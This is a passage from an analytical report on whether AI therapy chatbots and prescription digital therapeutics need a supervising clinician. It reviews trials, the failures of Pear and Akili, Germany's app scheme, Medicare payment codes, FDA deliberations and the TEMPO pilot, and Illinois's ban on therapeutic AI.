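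The study also provides little basis for judging the supervision. Innolitics, a consultancy that advises device makers, reports that Limbic's detector for suicidal thoughts and risk to others scored 0.69 on F1, a measure that combines the share of risky messages a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are genuine. A detector that caught 69% of risky messages and was right in 69% of its alarms would score 0.69. Unpacked's clinicians also review sessions, so they may catch some of what the detector misses, but perhaps only after the call has ended. Limbic could easily count how often clinicians change a treatment or take over, which would help in judging the supervision.

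### Other recent trials

Several trials published in 2026 compared different software without involving clinicians. *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 45 students to an AI that teaches skills for managing emotions, a general-purpose chatbot or a web page. Students practised as instructed in 71% of weeks with the purpose-built AI, 53% with the web page and 42% with the general-purpose chatbot. The sample was tiny, and Ye and colleagues do not claim that the tool treats any illness. *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (So, Sekizawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI feedback improves a fully self-guided internet course for depression. The AI does part of the work that a human supporter would do in a guided course.

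Longer use doesn't guarantee better results. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that access to a generative chatbot didn't reduce anxiety or depression in pregnant women and new mothers over a year. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review that found that depression improved modestly across trials, but that the trials were too weak to show whether the AI was responsible.

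It is unclear how much language models improve on older therapy chatbots that followed written rules. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) notes that few studies have compared the two directly.

### Who was supervising?

The table compares human involvement in the four studies that followed people using Therabot, Ash or Limbic Care.

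| Study | Comparison | Who supervised | How often they stepped in | Were participants already in care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list, assigned at random | Research staff, who read every reply after Therabot sent it | 28 times among 106 users | About 27% had some treatment |
| Ash | None | Clinicians, who checked flagged sessions and a random sample | No interventions reported | 24% in psychotherapy, 37% on psychiatric medication |
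| Limbic Care in the NHS | Worksheets, by the patient's choice | The clinicians leading the groups, while the company monitored the conversations | Not reported | Everyone |
| Limbic Care in the United States | Workbook, assigned at random | Nobody during use, but researchers read weekly health reports | Never | None in therapy, about 22% on medication |

Even the most closely supervised trials in the table didn't use the kind of supervision a tethered tool would normally have. Therabot's staff read everything but weren't the users' own therapists. The NHS clinicians knew their patients and chose the exercises, but Habicht and colleagues don't describe them reading the chats. None of these studies tested a system like Grow Therapy's, in which a therapist gets an occasional alert and can open a transcript if there is time.

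### The missing experiment

A trial could test both supervision and exclusion if it recruited people who want an AI tool and have no therapist. Researchers would randomly assign them to one of three groups:

- **Supervised use.** They get the tool and a professional who receives alerts, can read the conversations and can switch the tool off.
- **Unsupervised use.** They get the same tool with the same automatic safety checks, but no professional.
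- **Refusal.** They learn that the tool is only for people in care, and get information about how to find a therapist.

A trial could measure what the professional adds by comparing supervised with unsupervised use, and the effect of exclusion by comparing unsupervised use with being refused access. A tool restricted to people under professional care doesn't provide the professional, so most people like these would be refused. If supervised users did best and refused people did worst, supervision would be valuable, but the restriction could still be harmful.

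Researchers would need to follow the refused group as carefully as the others, recording how many people found a therapist, how many used ChatGPT instead and how many did nothing. Existing trials turned away many people without reporting what happened to them. McFadyen and colleagues screened 2,146 people and found 682 eligible. In the Ash study, 546 of the 845 people remaining after other exclusions didn't meet the clinical criteria.

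A trial can also compare a therapy chatbot with its most likely substitute, a general chatbot. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. A larger trial with the same design could estimate what people lose, if anything, by using ChatGPT instead of a purpose-built tool.

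Counting harms fairly would be difficult. A professional who reads transcripts will discover suicidal thoughts that nobody notices in the other groups, so supervision could appear to cause the problems it finds. Researchers would have to count harms the same way in every group, for instance from hospital records and regular interviews by staff who don't know who is in which group. The professionals should also have ordinary caseloads, because using research staff with time to read every message would repeat the main weakness of the Therabot study.

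Anyone can already download Ash and use it without supervision, so a trial could reasonably leave one group unsupervised, though some people may object. An independent committee could stop the trial if harms accumulated. Deciding whether to admit people with suicidal thoughts would be harder. Excluding them would make the trial safer, but they are probably among those for whom supervision matters most.

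### How many people would it need?

Suppose that 1% of unsupervised users have a serious adverse event, such as a suicide attempt or an emergency psychiatric admission, and that supervision halves this to 0.5%. Trials usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. They also usually use a two-sided 5% test, which has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number needed in each group is then approximately:

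(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle part of the formula reflects how much the number of events would vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the difference the trial is meant to detect. Even with 4,700 people in each group, researchers would expect only about 47 events without supervision and 24 with it.

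A trial with three groups of this size would need about 14,100 people, or 18,800 if a quarter dropped out. The Therabot trial gave its chatbot to 106 people. If the true rate of serious events were 1%, there would be about a one in three chance that nobody in a group that small had one.

Trials of rarer harms would have to be even larger. To detect a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, each group would need about 23,500 people. A trial could be smaller if supervision prevented far more than half of serious events. It could also be smaller if researchers counted more common warning signs, such as a large rise in symptoms, but preventing those rises wouldn't necessarily prevent suicide attempts.

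Testing whether supervision improves average symptoms would be much easier. For internet courses, human guidance had an effect size of about 0.15 on depression. A trial could detect an effect that small with about 700 people in each group, slightly more than twice the number who got the app in Limbic's American trial.

The companies probably have enough users for the larger trial too. Grow Therapy, with tens of thousands of clients using coach, could randomly vary whether therapists receive summaries of the chats, or how quickly someone responds to an alert. But all its clients have therapists, so a trial among them couldn't show what happens to people it refuses. A company with an open-access app, such as Slingshot, could better test that by randomly asking some new users to find a therapist first and following everyone it turned away.

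## What happened to digital treatments that required a prescription?

Since 2017 the FDA has let companies sell software that treats psychiatric conditions, as long as a clinician prescribes it. These prescription digital therapeutics are the longest-running American experiment in tying digital mental health treatment to a professional. The ones described here offer lessons, exercises or games, not free-form conversation.

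### From the FDA to the patient's phone

The prescription model began with reSET, an addiction app from the American company Pear Therapeutics. To sell such an app, a company must give the FDA clinical data showing that it delivers a recognised behavioural therapy. Later companies could also argue that their product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The drug company Otsuka compared its depression app, Rejoyn, with reSET, and Big Health compared its insomnia app, SleepioRx, with an earlier one from Pear.

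The FDA also reviews the label, which specifies who should use the product and what other care they should have. According to the FDA's decision, reproduced by Innolitics, reSET is for adults "currently enrolled in outpatient treatment under the supervision of a clinician". Rejoyn is for adults on antidepressants, "as an adjunct to clinician-managed outpatient care", according to the FDA (2024). SleepioRx has a looser label, "as an adjunct to usual care", and people with insomnia may usually get very little care.

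A clinician then orders the product. The Digital Therapeutics Alliance, a trade group, says that reSET patients download the app from an ordinary app store and receive an access code with the prescription. They aim to complete four lessons a week for 12 weeks. Each lesson lasts 10 to 20 minutes and is usually followed by a quiz. A patient who masters a lesson can spin a wheel for virtual rewards, which the clinic may exchange for real ones.

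Products differ in what they show the prescriber. reSET prompts patients every four days to report drug use and cravings, and clinicians can see the answers and the lessons completed on a dashboard. SleepioRx also has a dashboard. AASM's *FDA clears SleepioRx for chronic insomnia* describes a design in which the clinician introduces the app and later checks the patient's progress during a 90-day treatment.

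Rejoyn has no dashboard, and Otsuka (2024) warns that the app doesn't monitor symptoms and can't alert the prescriber. Patients who feel worse or have thoughts of self-harm must contact a professional, call 911 or go to an emergency room themselves.

### Does anyone check that care continues?

The access code shows only that somebody wrote a prescription. The FDA's rules for this class of software don't require the app to check that the patient is still seeing the prescriber. They do require a warning that the product isn't a stand-alone therapy, but patients can ignore it.

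The FDA also could have required a dashboard but didn't. When Otsuka compared Rejoyn with reSET, it listed the missing dashboard among the differences, and the agency accepted that these raised no new questions about safety or effectiveness. Scott (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, lists clinical data, software testing and labelling, but not follow-up appointments, as the agency's protections against the risk that a treatment fails and the patient gets worse.

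Getting the prescription can be quick too. Until the end of June 2026, GoodRx, an American site that sells discounted prescriptions, offered Rejoyn for a single payment of $99, which included a virtual consultation to see whether the app was suitable. The clinician on that call does not have to be the one who prescribes the patient's antidepressant. A patient could therefore meet the label's conditions even if the clinician who manages their depression does not know they use the app, and this would not count as tethered access.

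Companies have a commercial reason to make prescriptions easy to get. The maker of Leva, a pelvic-floor device, had seven sales representatives for a market of tens of millions of women (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2024). The company tried asking patients to print a form and take it to their doctor, which Peter Ax, the head of the telehealth company UpScriptHealth, calls "a lot of friction". Patients can instead click a link on Leva's website and talk to an UpScriptHealth physician. Members of Congress have questioned similar partnerships between drug companies and telehealth firms.

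### What the trials found

The table gives the main trial behind each of five products.

| Product | Condition | People in the trial | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reSET | Drug addiction | 507 | Standard treatment with more therapy hours but no rewards | 29.7% abstinent in weeks 9 to 12, against 16.0% |
| reSET-O | Opioid addiction | 170 | The same treatment without the software | 17.6% dropped out, against 31.6% |
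| Rejoyn | Depression | 386 | A sham app | 1.8 points more improvement on a 60-point scale, narrowly missing significance |
| SleepioRx | Insomnia | 336 | Online advice about sleep habits | 2.4 points more improvement on a 28-point scale |
| Motivista | Negative symptoms of schizophrenia | 464 | A control app | 2.6 points more improvement on a scale of motivation and pleasure |

In the reSET trial, the software replaced two of the four to six hours of therapy that patients would normally have had each week, which makes the result look especially impressive. But patients using the software could also earn rewards for completing lessons and for negative drug tests, and the comparison group could not. Rewards for abstinence are themselves a treatment, so we can't tell from the trial how much the lessons contributed.

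The trial of reSET-O avoided this problem by offering rewards to both groups. Everyone also took buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction, and saw a clinician every other week. According to Innolitics, fewer people using the software dropped out, but the trial didn't establish a worthwhile benefit for abstinence, its main outcome. Keeping people in treatment is valuable, though a more modest achievement than getting them off drugs.

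Rejoyn combines short lessons with an exercise in remembering the emotions on a series of faces. People in the sham group remembered shapes instead. The planned main analysis covered the 354 people who had completed at least one session and given a later depression score. Rejoyn's advantage on that score was 1.78 points (p = 0.057). If the app had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this big about 5.7% of the time, which is above the 4.9% limit the researchers had set.

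With all 386 people included and missing scores estimated, the advantage was 2.12 points (p = 0.021). I wouldn't make much of whether the result was statistically significant. The effect is small either way, and in the main analysis group it had shrunk to about 1 point four weeks after treatment ended. On the PHQ-9, Rejoyn beat the sham app by 1.6 points in that group, while unguided internet courses beat a waiting list by 2.5 points, though a sham app is a tougher comparison than a waiting list.

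Participants in the Rejoyn trial also got far more attention than the product provides. Researchers spoke to them by phone or video every week during treatment and followed up when they missed sessions. Both groups got this contact, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it may help explain why people completed 15 of the 18 sessions on average. The researchers judged that Rejoyn caused no adverse events. Six people using it and nine using the sham reported clinically important suicidal thoughts during treatment. The weekly contact gave researchers a chance to notice such thoughts, but after an ordinary prescription, whether anyone notices depends on what other care the patient has.

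Big Health recruited its participants through social media, so its trial is closer to ordinary consumer use. Innolitics reports that SleepioRx's advantage grew from 2.4 points at 10 weeks to 3.1 at 24 weeks, and that there were no adverse events. However, only 138 of the 168 people in the SleepioRx group gave an insomnia score at 10 weeks, compared with 156 of 168 in the advice group.

Motivista, the newest of the five, was the first treatment with FDA authorisation specifically for negative symptoms, which include low motivation and social withdrawal. *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* (Kuntz, 2026) reported its clearance in October 2026. The label again requires "clinician-managed outpatient care", and the patient's hallucinations and delusions must be stable.

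The trial had 464 participants (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). They had all been on stable antipsychotic medication for at least 12 weeks, according to the protocol, *Effectiveness, Engagement, and Safety of a Digital Therapeutic (CT-155/BI 3972080)*. After 16 weeks, the effect size was 0.36, between small and medium, and there were no serious adverse events related to treatment. At week 15, about 70% of Motivista users were using the app consistently, compared with 77% of those with the control app, so more consistent use doesn't explain Motivista's better results.

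These trials show that software can add some benefit to care, at least for a few months. But none of them compared patients who had a clinician with patients who didn't, so they can't show whether requiring a prescription made the software safer or more effective.

### How Pear lost three-quarters of its prescriptions

Pear Therapeutics had the first authorised product, reSET, and later added reSET-O and an insomnia app. For 2021, Pear reported more than 14,000 prescriptions, of which patients filled about 51%. Its revenue that year was $4.2 million.

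Pear gave investors a hypothetical example in which, of 100 prescriptions written, patients fill 50 and insurers or others pay for 25. The real figures seem to have been close. Managed Healthcare Executive's *What Does Pear Therapeutics Bankruptcy Mean for PDTs* reports that Pear expected an average price of $1,150 to $1,350 per prescription in 2022. If the price was similar in 2021, its revenue of $4.2 million that year would represent about 3,400 paid prescriptions, or a quarter of those written.

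Pear's targets for 2022 were 35,000 to 45,000 prescriptions and $14 million to $16 million in revenue. The midpoints imply that about 12,000 of 40,000 prescriptions would be paid for, or 30%, only slightly better than the earlier rate. The company was also spending heavily on research, and it laid off more than 20% of its staff that autumn.

Pear filed for bankruptcy on April 7, 2023, less than two years after going public in a deal that valued it at $1.6 billion. mHealthIntelligence's *Digital Therapeutics Provider Files for Bankruptcy, Cuts 92% of Workforce* reported that Pear had stopped accepting new prescriptions and providing refills. Patients could therefore lose the treatment even if their doctors were willing to prescribe it.

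### Was the prescription rule to blame?

Industry insiders mostly blamed reimbursement. In AIS Health's *Pear Bankruptcy Filing Highlights Reimbursement Barriers for Digital Therapeutics*, they say that it was hard to get insurers to pay and that investors had become wary of companies that promised growth but made no profit.

In Pear's hypothetical, non-payment and unfilled prescriptions reduce revenue equally. Revenue would have doubled if insurers had paid for all 50 filled prescriptions, or if patients had filled all 100 and insurers had still paid for half. The two problems are connected, because some patients probably gave up when they learned that their insurer wouldn't pay. Others may have lost interest or never got the app working.

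The prescription rule probably did not cause either loss, since both happened after a clinician had agreed to prescribe. These figures don't capture the rule's main drawback, because they leave out everyone who might have wanted the app but never asked a doctor, or asked one who had never heard of it.

People in the Rejoyn and Motivista trials used their apps a good deal, although weak engagement is a common complaint about health apps. They had volunteered for research, however, and someone called the Rejoyn participants every week. Pear's 51% is a better guide to how many ordinary patients get started, though it doesn't show how many finished.

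Regulatory cost seems to have mattered more for Woebot, an older therapy chatbot that relied mainly on replies people had written in advance. Woebot Health first offered its app freely to the public, but later required new users to enter an access code from a partner such as a health provider or employer. Someone who got a code from an employer might have no clinician.

Woebot Health shut its app down on June 30, 2025, without having obtained FDA authorisation. Its founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements while the agency hadn't settled how to regulate language models. Pear had paid for authorisation but then couldn't collect enough money from its products. Neither failure shows that patients disliked having a professional involved.

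Newer companies still face the payment problem. Boehringer Ingelheim, a large drug company that had co-developed Motivista with Click Therapeutics, gave Click the rights to sell the app and a $50 million investment, TechTarget reported before the app's clearance. Click is now urging insurers and state Medicaid programmes to pay for it. Rejoyn's $99 price was less than a tenth of what Pear had hoped to charge, and it applied only to patients who paid cash and agreed not to seek reimbursement.

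### Akili stopped requiring a prescription

Akili's experience is the closest there is to a test of removing the prescription requirement. Its video game EndeavorRx trains attention in children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In 2022, 1,719 clinicians wrote 4,558 prescriptions for it, including 1,317 refills, according to AIS Health. That is an average of fewer than two new prescriptions per clinician that year. Families paid for 94% of the prescriptions themselves, and insurers paid for 3%.

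Akili had little insurance revenue to lose by giving up prescriptions. In 2023 it released EndeavorOTC, a version for adults sold without a prescription, and announced that it would move its business to direct sales. The FDA authorised over-the-counter sale in 2024.

Akili reported that its revenue rose from about $0.3 million in 2022 to about $1.7 million in 2023. That was still far below its costs, and Virtual Therapeutics bought the company in 2024 for about $34 million. Removing the prescription requirement seems to have helped Akili find customers, but it didn't make the business viable.

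The trial of the adult version followed 221 people for six weeks and had no control group. Most improved on a computerised test of attention. About 5% reported side effects, such as headache or nausea, none of them serious. People often improve on a test the second time they take it, so the safety results are more convincing than the evidence of benefit.

This is a weak test because several things changed at once. Adults replaced children as the main customers, and Akili changed its advertising and how it charged. Its sales figures don't show how many buyers had a doctor treating their ADHD, or whether anyone put off seeing a doctor because they had bought the game. The game also doesn't hold conversations, so we can learn little from its record about the dangers of selling an AI therapist the same way.

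The FDA defines this class of ADHD software as "an adjunct to clinician supervised treatment". Scott lists EndeavorOTC in the same class, although adults can buy it without speaking to a clinician. The word "adjunct" in a regulation therefore doesn't guarantee that users are receiving the treatment the software is meant to supplement.

### Germany lets insurers approve an app

Germany solved the payment problem by law. Since 2020, its statutory health insurers, which cover about 90% of the population, have had to pay for any app on an official list of digital health applications (DiGA, in the German abbreviation). The list includes apps for depression, anxiety, insomnia and many physical conditions.

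A doctor or psychotherapist can prescribe one of these apps, or the patient can apply directly to the insurer with proof of a relevant diagnosis. In both cases the insurer issues an activation code, usually for 90 days of use. The second route requires a professional to have made the diagnosis at some point, but no professional has to be treating the patient now or know about the app.

By the end of September 2022, doctors and insurers had issued about 203,000 prescriptions and approvals, and patients had activated about 164,000 of them (81%), according to the national association of statutory insurers. By the end of 2023, total activations had reached about 374,000, at a cost of €126 million.

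Germany's activation rate of 81% is much higher than Pear's 51%, and German patients generally pay nothing. The comparison is rough, because the German figure covers apps for many conditions, including back pain and tinnitus, while Pear's patients mostly had addictions or insomnia. Still, it suggests that payment explains much of what went wrong for Pear, since German doctors also prescribe the apps and their patients usually go on to use them.

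Much less is known about how German patients fare afterwards. An app can join the list provisionally for a year while its maker gathers evidence of benefit, and most apps have started this way. Some later left the list because their makers couldn't show a benefit. A 2024 law requires makers to report results from routine use and ties at least 20% of the price to performance.

Researchers could use German data to test whether getting an app through a doctor changes how patients fare, which American trials have not established. They could compare people who got an app from a doctor with people who got the same app from their insurer, and count how many in each group finished, improved or needed emergency care. The groups would differ in other ways, since people who apply to an insurer themselves may be more motivated. But insurers hold records on both groups, including later hospital stays,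 so the comparison would be cheap and could detect rare harms that small trials miss.

### Medicare pays for follow-up

In January 2025, Medicare introduced three payment codes for digital mental health treatment. The first pays a clinician for supplying an authorised device and teaching the patient to use it. The second covers the first 20 minutes the clinician spends in a month managing its use, including looking at the patient's data, and the third covers each further 20 minutes. To bill for a month's management, the clinician must communicate with the patient or a caregiver at least once that month.

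The codes require ongoing treatment by the clinician who bills. That clinician must order the device and use it as part of their own plan for the patient's behavioural health care. This is much closer to tethered access than the FDA's prescription rule is, because a telehealth doctor who approves an app in one call and never sees the patient again wouldn't qualify for payment.

But these conditions determine whether clinicians get paid, not who can use the app. A patient on Medicare could still buy Rejoyn with their own money after a single consultation. A clinician can also bill for supplying a device without ever billing for a month of follow-up, and may prefer to do so if 20 minutes of management pays less than an ordinary appointment. Clinicians also take a financial risk, since they must pay for the device before Medicare pays them. Rejoyn has no dashboard to review, so a clinician would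 have to rely on what the patient reports.

In practice, an American prescription for a digital therapeutic has guaranteed one decision by a clinician. Some products also give that clinician a dashboard, but the figures from Pear and Akili don't show how often anyone looked at one. Refills offer another chance for contact, and Akili's prescribers wrote about four for every ten new prescriptions in 2022. However, a clinician can often renew a prescription without seeing the patient. Companies and regulators tracked prescriptions, lessons and symptoms, but they could have learned much more about supervision by also counting how many patients spoke to their prescriber again before the treatment ended.

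## What do regulators and lawmakers require?

American regulators haven't decided whether a person who uses an AI therapist must also have a human clinician. The FDA put versions of that question to its Digital Health Advisory Committee on November 6, 2025. The committee's outside experts advise the agency but don't make its rules.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee considered only software sold as treatment. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, opened the meeting by saying that it would not focus on broadly available generative AI platforms (transcript, *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2025), so the discussion largely left out general-purpose chatbots, which account for almost all the documented harm.

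### A device that needs a clinician less and less

The FDA asked the committee to imagine a language-model therapist for depression, then removed the clinician in stages.

In the first version, the patient has a prescriber but refuses therapy. This patient would meet a rule that accepts any treating clinician but not one that requires a therapist.

According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members wanted the clinician to evaluate the patient fully before prescribing the tool and to check for other causes of the symptoms, such as substance use or a metabolic condition. They also wanted the patient and clinician to agree in advance what to do if symptoms get worse. Members wanted the tool's maker to plan how the prescriber would get information about the patient's use of it, and suggested a one-tap button for getting further help.

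These additions would bring a one-off prescription much closer to tethered access. They also go further than what the FDA required for Rejoyn, the depression app it authorised without a dashboard for the prescriber. But the summary doesn't mention a follow-up appointment.

The FDA then described three further versions:

- People with a diagnosis of depression can buy the device without a prescription.
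- The device diagnoses and treats depression itself, with no clinician involved.
- It does the same for several conditions related to sadness, for people who may have no diagnosis and haven't seen a clinician.

The summary gives one set of answers for all three, so it doesn't show how much more the committee worried about the last version than the first. Members were more comfortable with software treating mild symptoms than with it treating moderate or severe depression. That fits the evidence from internet courses, where human guidance helped more as severity rose.

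Members also thought the device should be able to confirm that the user has a diagnosed depressive disorder. This would be a sensible check on over-the-counter sales, but it is harder to apply to a device meant for people without a diagnosis, unless the device's own diagnosis counts.

For the autonomous device, the committee said it may be important for trials to show that it performs as well as one with human involvement. Such a trial is feasible if it measures only average symptoms. Suppose researchers would accept a disadvantage of up to 0.20 in effect size, the limit that the European trial of blended care used. If the two versions really work equally well, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of showing this is approximately:

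2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.20² ≈ 390

A trial of about 800 people could show that the device relieves depression about as well without supervision as with it, but would be far too small to compare rates of suicide attempts. The committee also asked for independent investigators and a long follow-up, which would help detect harms that develop slowly.

The FDA's last question to the committee was about patients aged 21 or younger. The committee wanted large trials run by specialists, a device designed for each age group, and special training for anyone allowed to prescribe it. It also suggested sharing the device's data with the prescribing physician. But members saw a benefit for young people who can't see a therapist because of stigma or their parents' resistance, and a strict requirement to be under a professional's care would exclude them.

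### The FDA's two scales of risk

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. It suggests rating each function of a device both on how independently it acts and on how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer.

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four positions on the first scale. A function can give information without directing anyone, direct someone to act, act under a clinician's supervision, or act on its own. A score for future heart disease risk belongs in the first position, and a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care belongs in the second.

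The second scale can matter more than the first. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks as high risk, even though the software only provides information, while advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks as low risk. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

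Tools that patients use themselves may rank higher on the second scale. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that a standard disclaimer telling users to talk to their doctor may not make an output less directive. For example, a chatbot that tells someone how to reduce a dose has still given that instruction, even if it then recommends seeing a doctor.

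The FDA would also judge whole, realistic conversations, since one that begins with general information can drift into telling the user what to do. It would count too many referrals as harmful, as well as too few. This matters for a tethered tool because its maker may find it safest to send every difficult conversation to the therapist, who then has more alerts to handle.

An AI therapist only talks, so its place on the first scale isn't obvious. Innolitics' later article, *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), places Unpacked, Limbic's telephone therapist, among functions that act under a clinician's supervision. If the FDA instead treated therapy as information, adding a clinician might not change the tool's position, because the scale separates supervised from unsupervised tools only when they take action.

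The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations, and the FDA asks whether supervisory software could do some of the monitoring. This could all be done without restricting who can use the product.

None of this is required. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. It also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The FDA can already authorise some supervised tools under its existing rules. In December 2025 it cleared a product from UpDoc in which a voice agent talks to patients but, according to Innolitics, a fixed protocol operates behind the conversation.

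### Who should be accountable?

The FDA accepted comments until October 19, 2026, and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Some are directly relevant to how much value a supervising professional adds.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents device makers and AI developers among many other businesses, objected to treating tools as riskier just because patients use them. It wants the FDA to consider what happens between a tool's output and any medical decision, including whether a human reviews the output, how qualified the reviewer is and how urgent the situation is. A tool that collects information for the next appointment is less dangerous than one that recommends changing a dose today.

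That distinction is reasonable, but it is little help with a chatbot like Grow Therapy's coach, whose replies reach the client before the therapist sees them. If the FDA gives credit for a human reviewer, the amount should depend on whether the reviewer usually sees the chatbot's reply before the patient acts on it.

Groups representing health care providers asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). A therapist can judge whether a client is well enough to use a chatbot, but can't test how the model behaves after 300 messages or find out whether the developer changed it last night.

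A law could divide responsibility along those lines, making the company responsible for the software and the therapist responsible for decisions about the client. Grow's consultation form already makes its therapists fully responsible for clinical decisions. A rule requiring a professional would be unfair to therapists if it also let the developer shift the blame for its own mistakes onto them.

### Medicare and the TEMPO pilot

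The clearest federal requirement for supervision comes from ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare payment experiment that began on July 5, 2026. It pays organisations to treat long-term conditions with the help of technology, and its behavioural health track covers depression and anxiety. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, says in its *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* that the care may be "technology-led, clinician-supervised", with software delivering the treatment directly.

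Each organisation must enrol in Medicare as a health care provider, meet state licensing rules and appoint a physician to oversee care. Patients can sign up directly, without a referral or an existing therapist. The organisation they join becomes responsible for their care.

The organisation must also send updates to the patient's primary care or referring clinician when treatment starts, when it ends and at certain points in between. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, that clinician can bill about $30 once every four months for reviewing an update and recording what they did about it, plus about $10 the first time. Professionals are paid under few other rules to read about a patient's use of software, though three short reviews a year wouldn't catch a crisis.

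No generative AI therapist had the necessary FDA authorisation when ACCESS began. The FDA therefore created the TEMPO pilot, in which it agrees not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation, for selected devices. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* limits this to devices used within ACCESS and meant for use with "clinician-supervised outpatient treatment". The protection would not cover sales of the same unauthorised device to the general public.

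The companies must collect data on how patients fare, and the FDA expects them to eventually apply for authorisation. The agency plans to choose about ten manufacturers for each of the four groups of conditions that ACCESS covers. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) says that the agency hasn't yet evaluated whether the chosen devices work for their intended uses. Patients must give special consent after learning that the device is in a pilot and that the FDA will receive some of their data.

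As of August 21, the FDA had chosen four companies, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. Two of them treat mental health problems:

| | Limbic's Unpacked | SonderMind's app |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | An AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone | A smartphone app helps reduce depression or anxiety |
| For whom | Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety | Adults aged 22 or older with moderate depression or anxiety |
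| Human care | Limbic's own clinicians supervise every patient | Patients use it alongside therapy or medication |
| Some of the people excluded | People with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or an eating disorder | People with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder |

Someone taking an antidepressant could apparently qualify for SonderMind's app without a therapist, but they would still need to be in supervised care through ACCESS.

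TEMPO creates tethered access but lets the company supply the professional, so the clinician who should stop a bad treatment may work for the company that sells it. TEMPO's published eligibility criteria set no minimum number of conversations for a clinician to read and no deadline for answering an alert. Instead, the FDA expects each company to submit a plan for reducing risks, so the quality of supervision could vary considerably between devices.

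### How much supervision can $180 buy?

ACCESS pays little for mental health care. Mondaq's *CMS ACCESS Model Update* gives the rate as $180 per patient for the first year and $90 for a follow-on year. Medicare pays 80% of that, or $144 in the first year, and the patient owes the rest. Medicare holds back half of its share until it has assessed the organisation's results.

Limbic is waiving the patient's share of the payment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, so it can receive at most $144 per patient for a first year of treatment. If a clinician costs $72 an hour, $144 covers two hours, with nothing left for software or other costs. The clinician could read 24 transcripts in that time, at five minutes each, but would then have no time to speak to the patient.

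Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare that the low rates almost assume companies will use technology to cut costs. He also said clinicians remain critically important. Both can be true if most patients need very little of a clinician's time. But the low rates give every company in the programme a strong reason to provide as little supervision as it can.

Paying for results should discourage the worst neglect. In the behavioural health track, an organisation receives its full payment only if enough patients improve on the depression or anxiety questionnaire. But a rare disaster such as a suicide would hardly change the percentage who improve, so the payment rewards average improvement much more than suicide prevention.

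ACCESS may also produce evidence that earlier trials didn't. CMS says it may randomly assign a small share of people who try to enrol to a control group, which keeps ordinary Medicare services but doesn't get the programme. Researchers could then study what happens when people want technology-supported care and can't have it. The results would cover many organisations and kinds of software, so CMS would need to report AI therapy separately. They also couldn't show the effects of unsupervised AI, because everyone in the programme has a clinician.

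More AI companies may join. In April 2026, CMS (2026) listed Slingshot AI, Jimini Health and Headspace among more than 150 organisations it had accepted as applicants, though this didn't guarantee them a place. Slingshot makes Ash, which anyone can download. If Slingshot takes part, it could offer a supervised service to Medicare patients while still offering an unsupervised one to everyone else, and comparing the two would be useful.

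### State laws

Some states' rules on AI therapy depend little on whether the user has a therapist. Illinois passed one of the strictest laws, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy there, and they may not let an AI communicate with clients therapeutically, make therapeutic decisions by itself or detect clients' emotions.

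A therapist in Illinois can still use AI for paperwork and some kinds of support, such as preparing notes. The therapist must take full responsibility for the result and needs the client's written consent before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session. AI may also draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

The Illinois law doesn't let clients talk to a therapeutic AI even if they have a therapist, so it doesn't create tethered access. The ban applies even if the therapist reads the chatbot's transcripts every evening. It also seems to apply if the therapist approves every message, since the AI would still be communicating with the client, though a therapist could argue that an approved message is their own.

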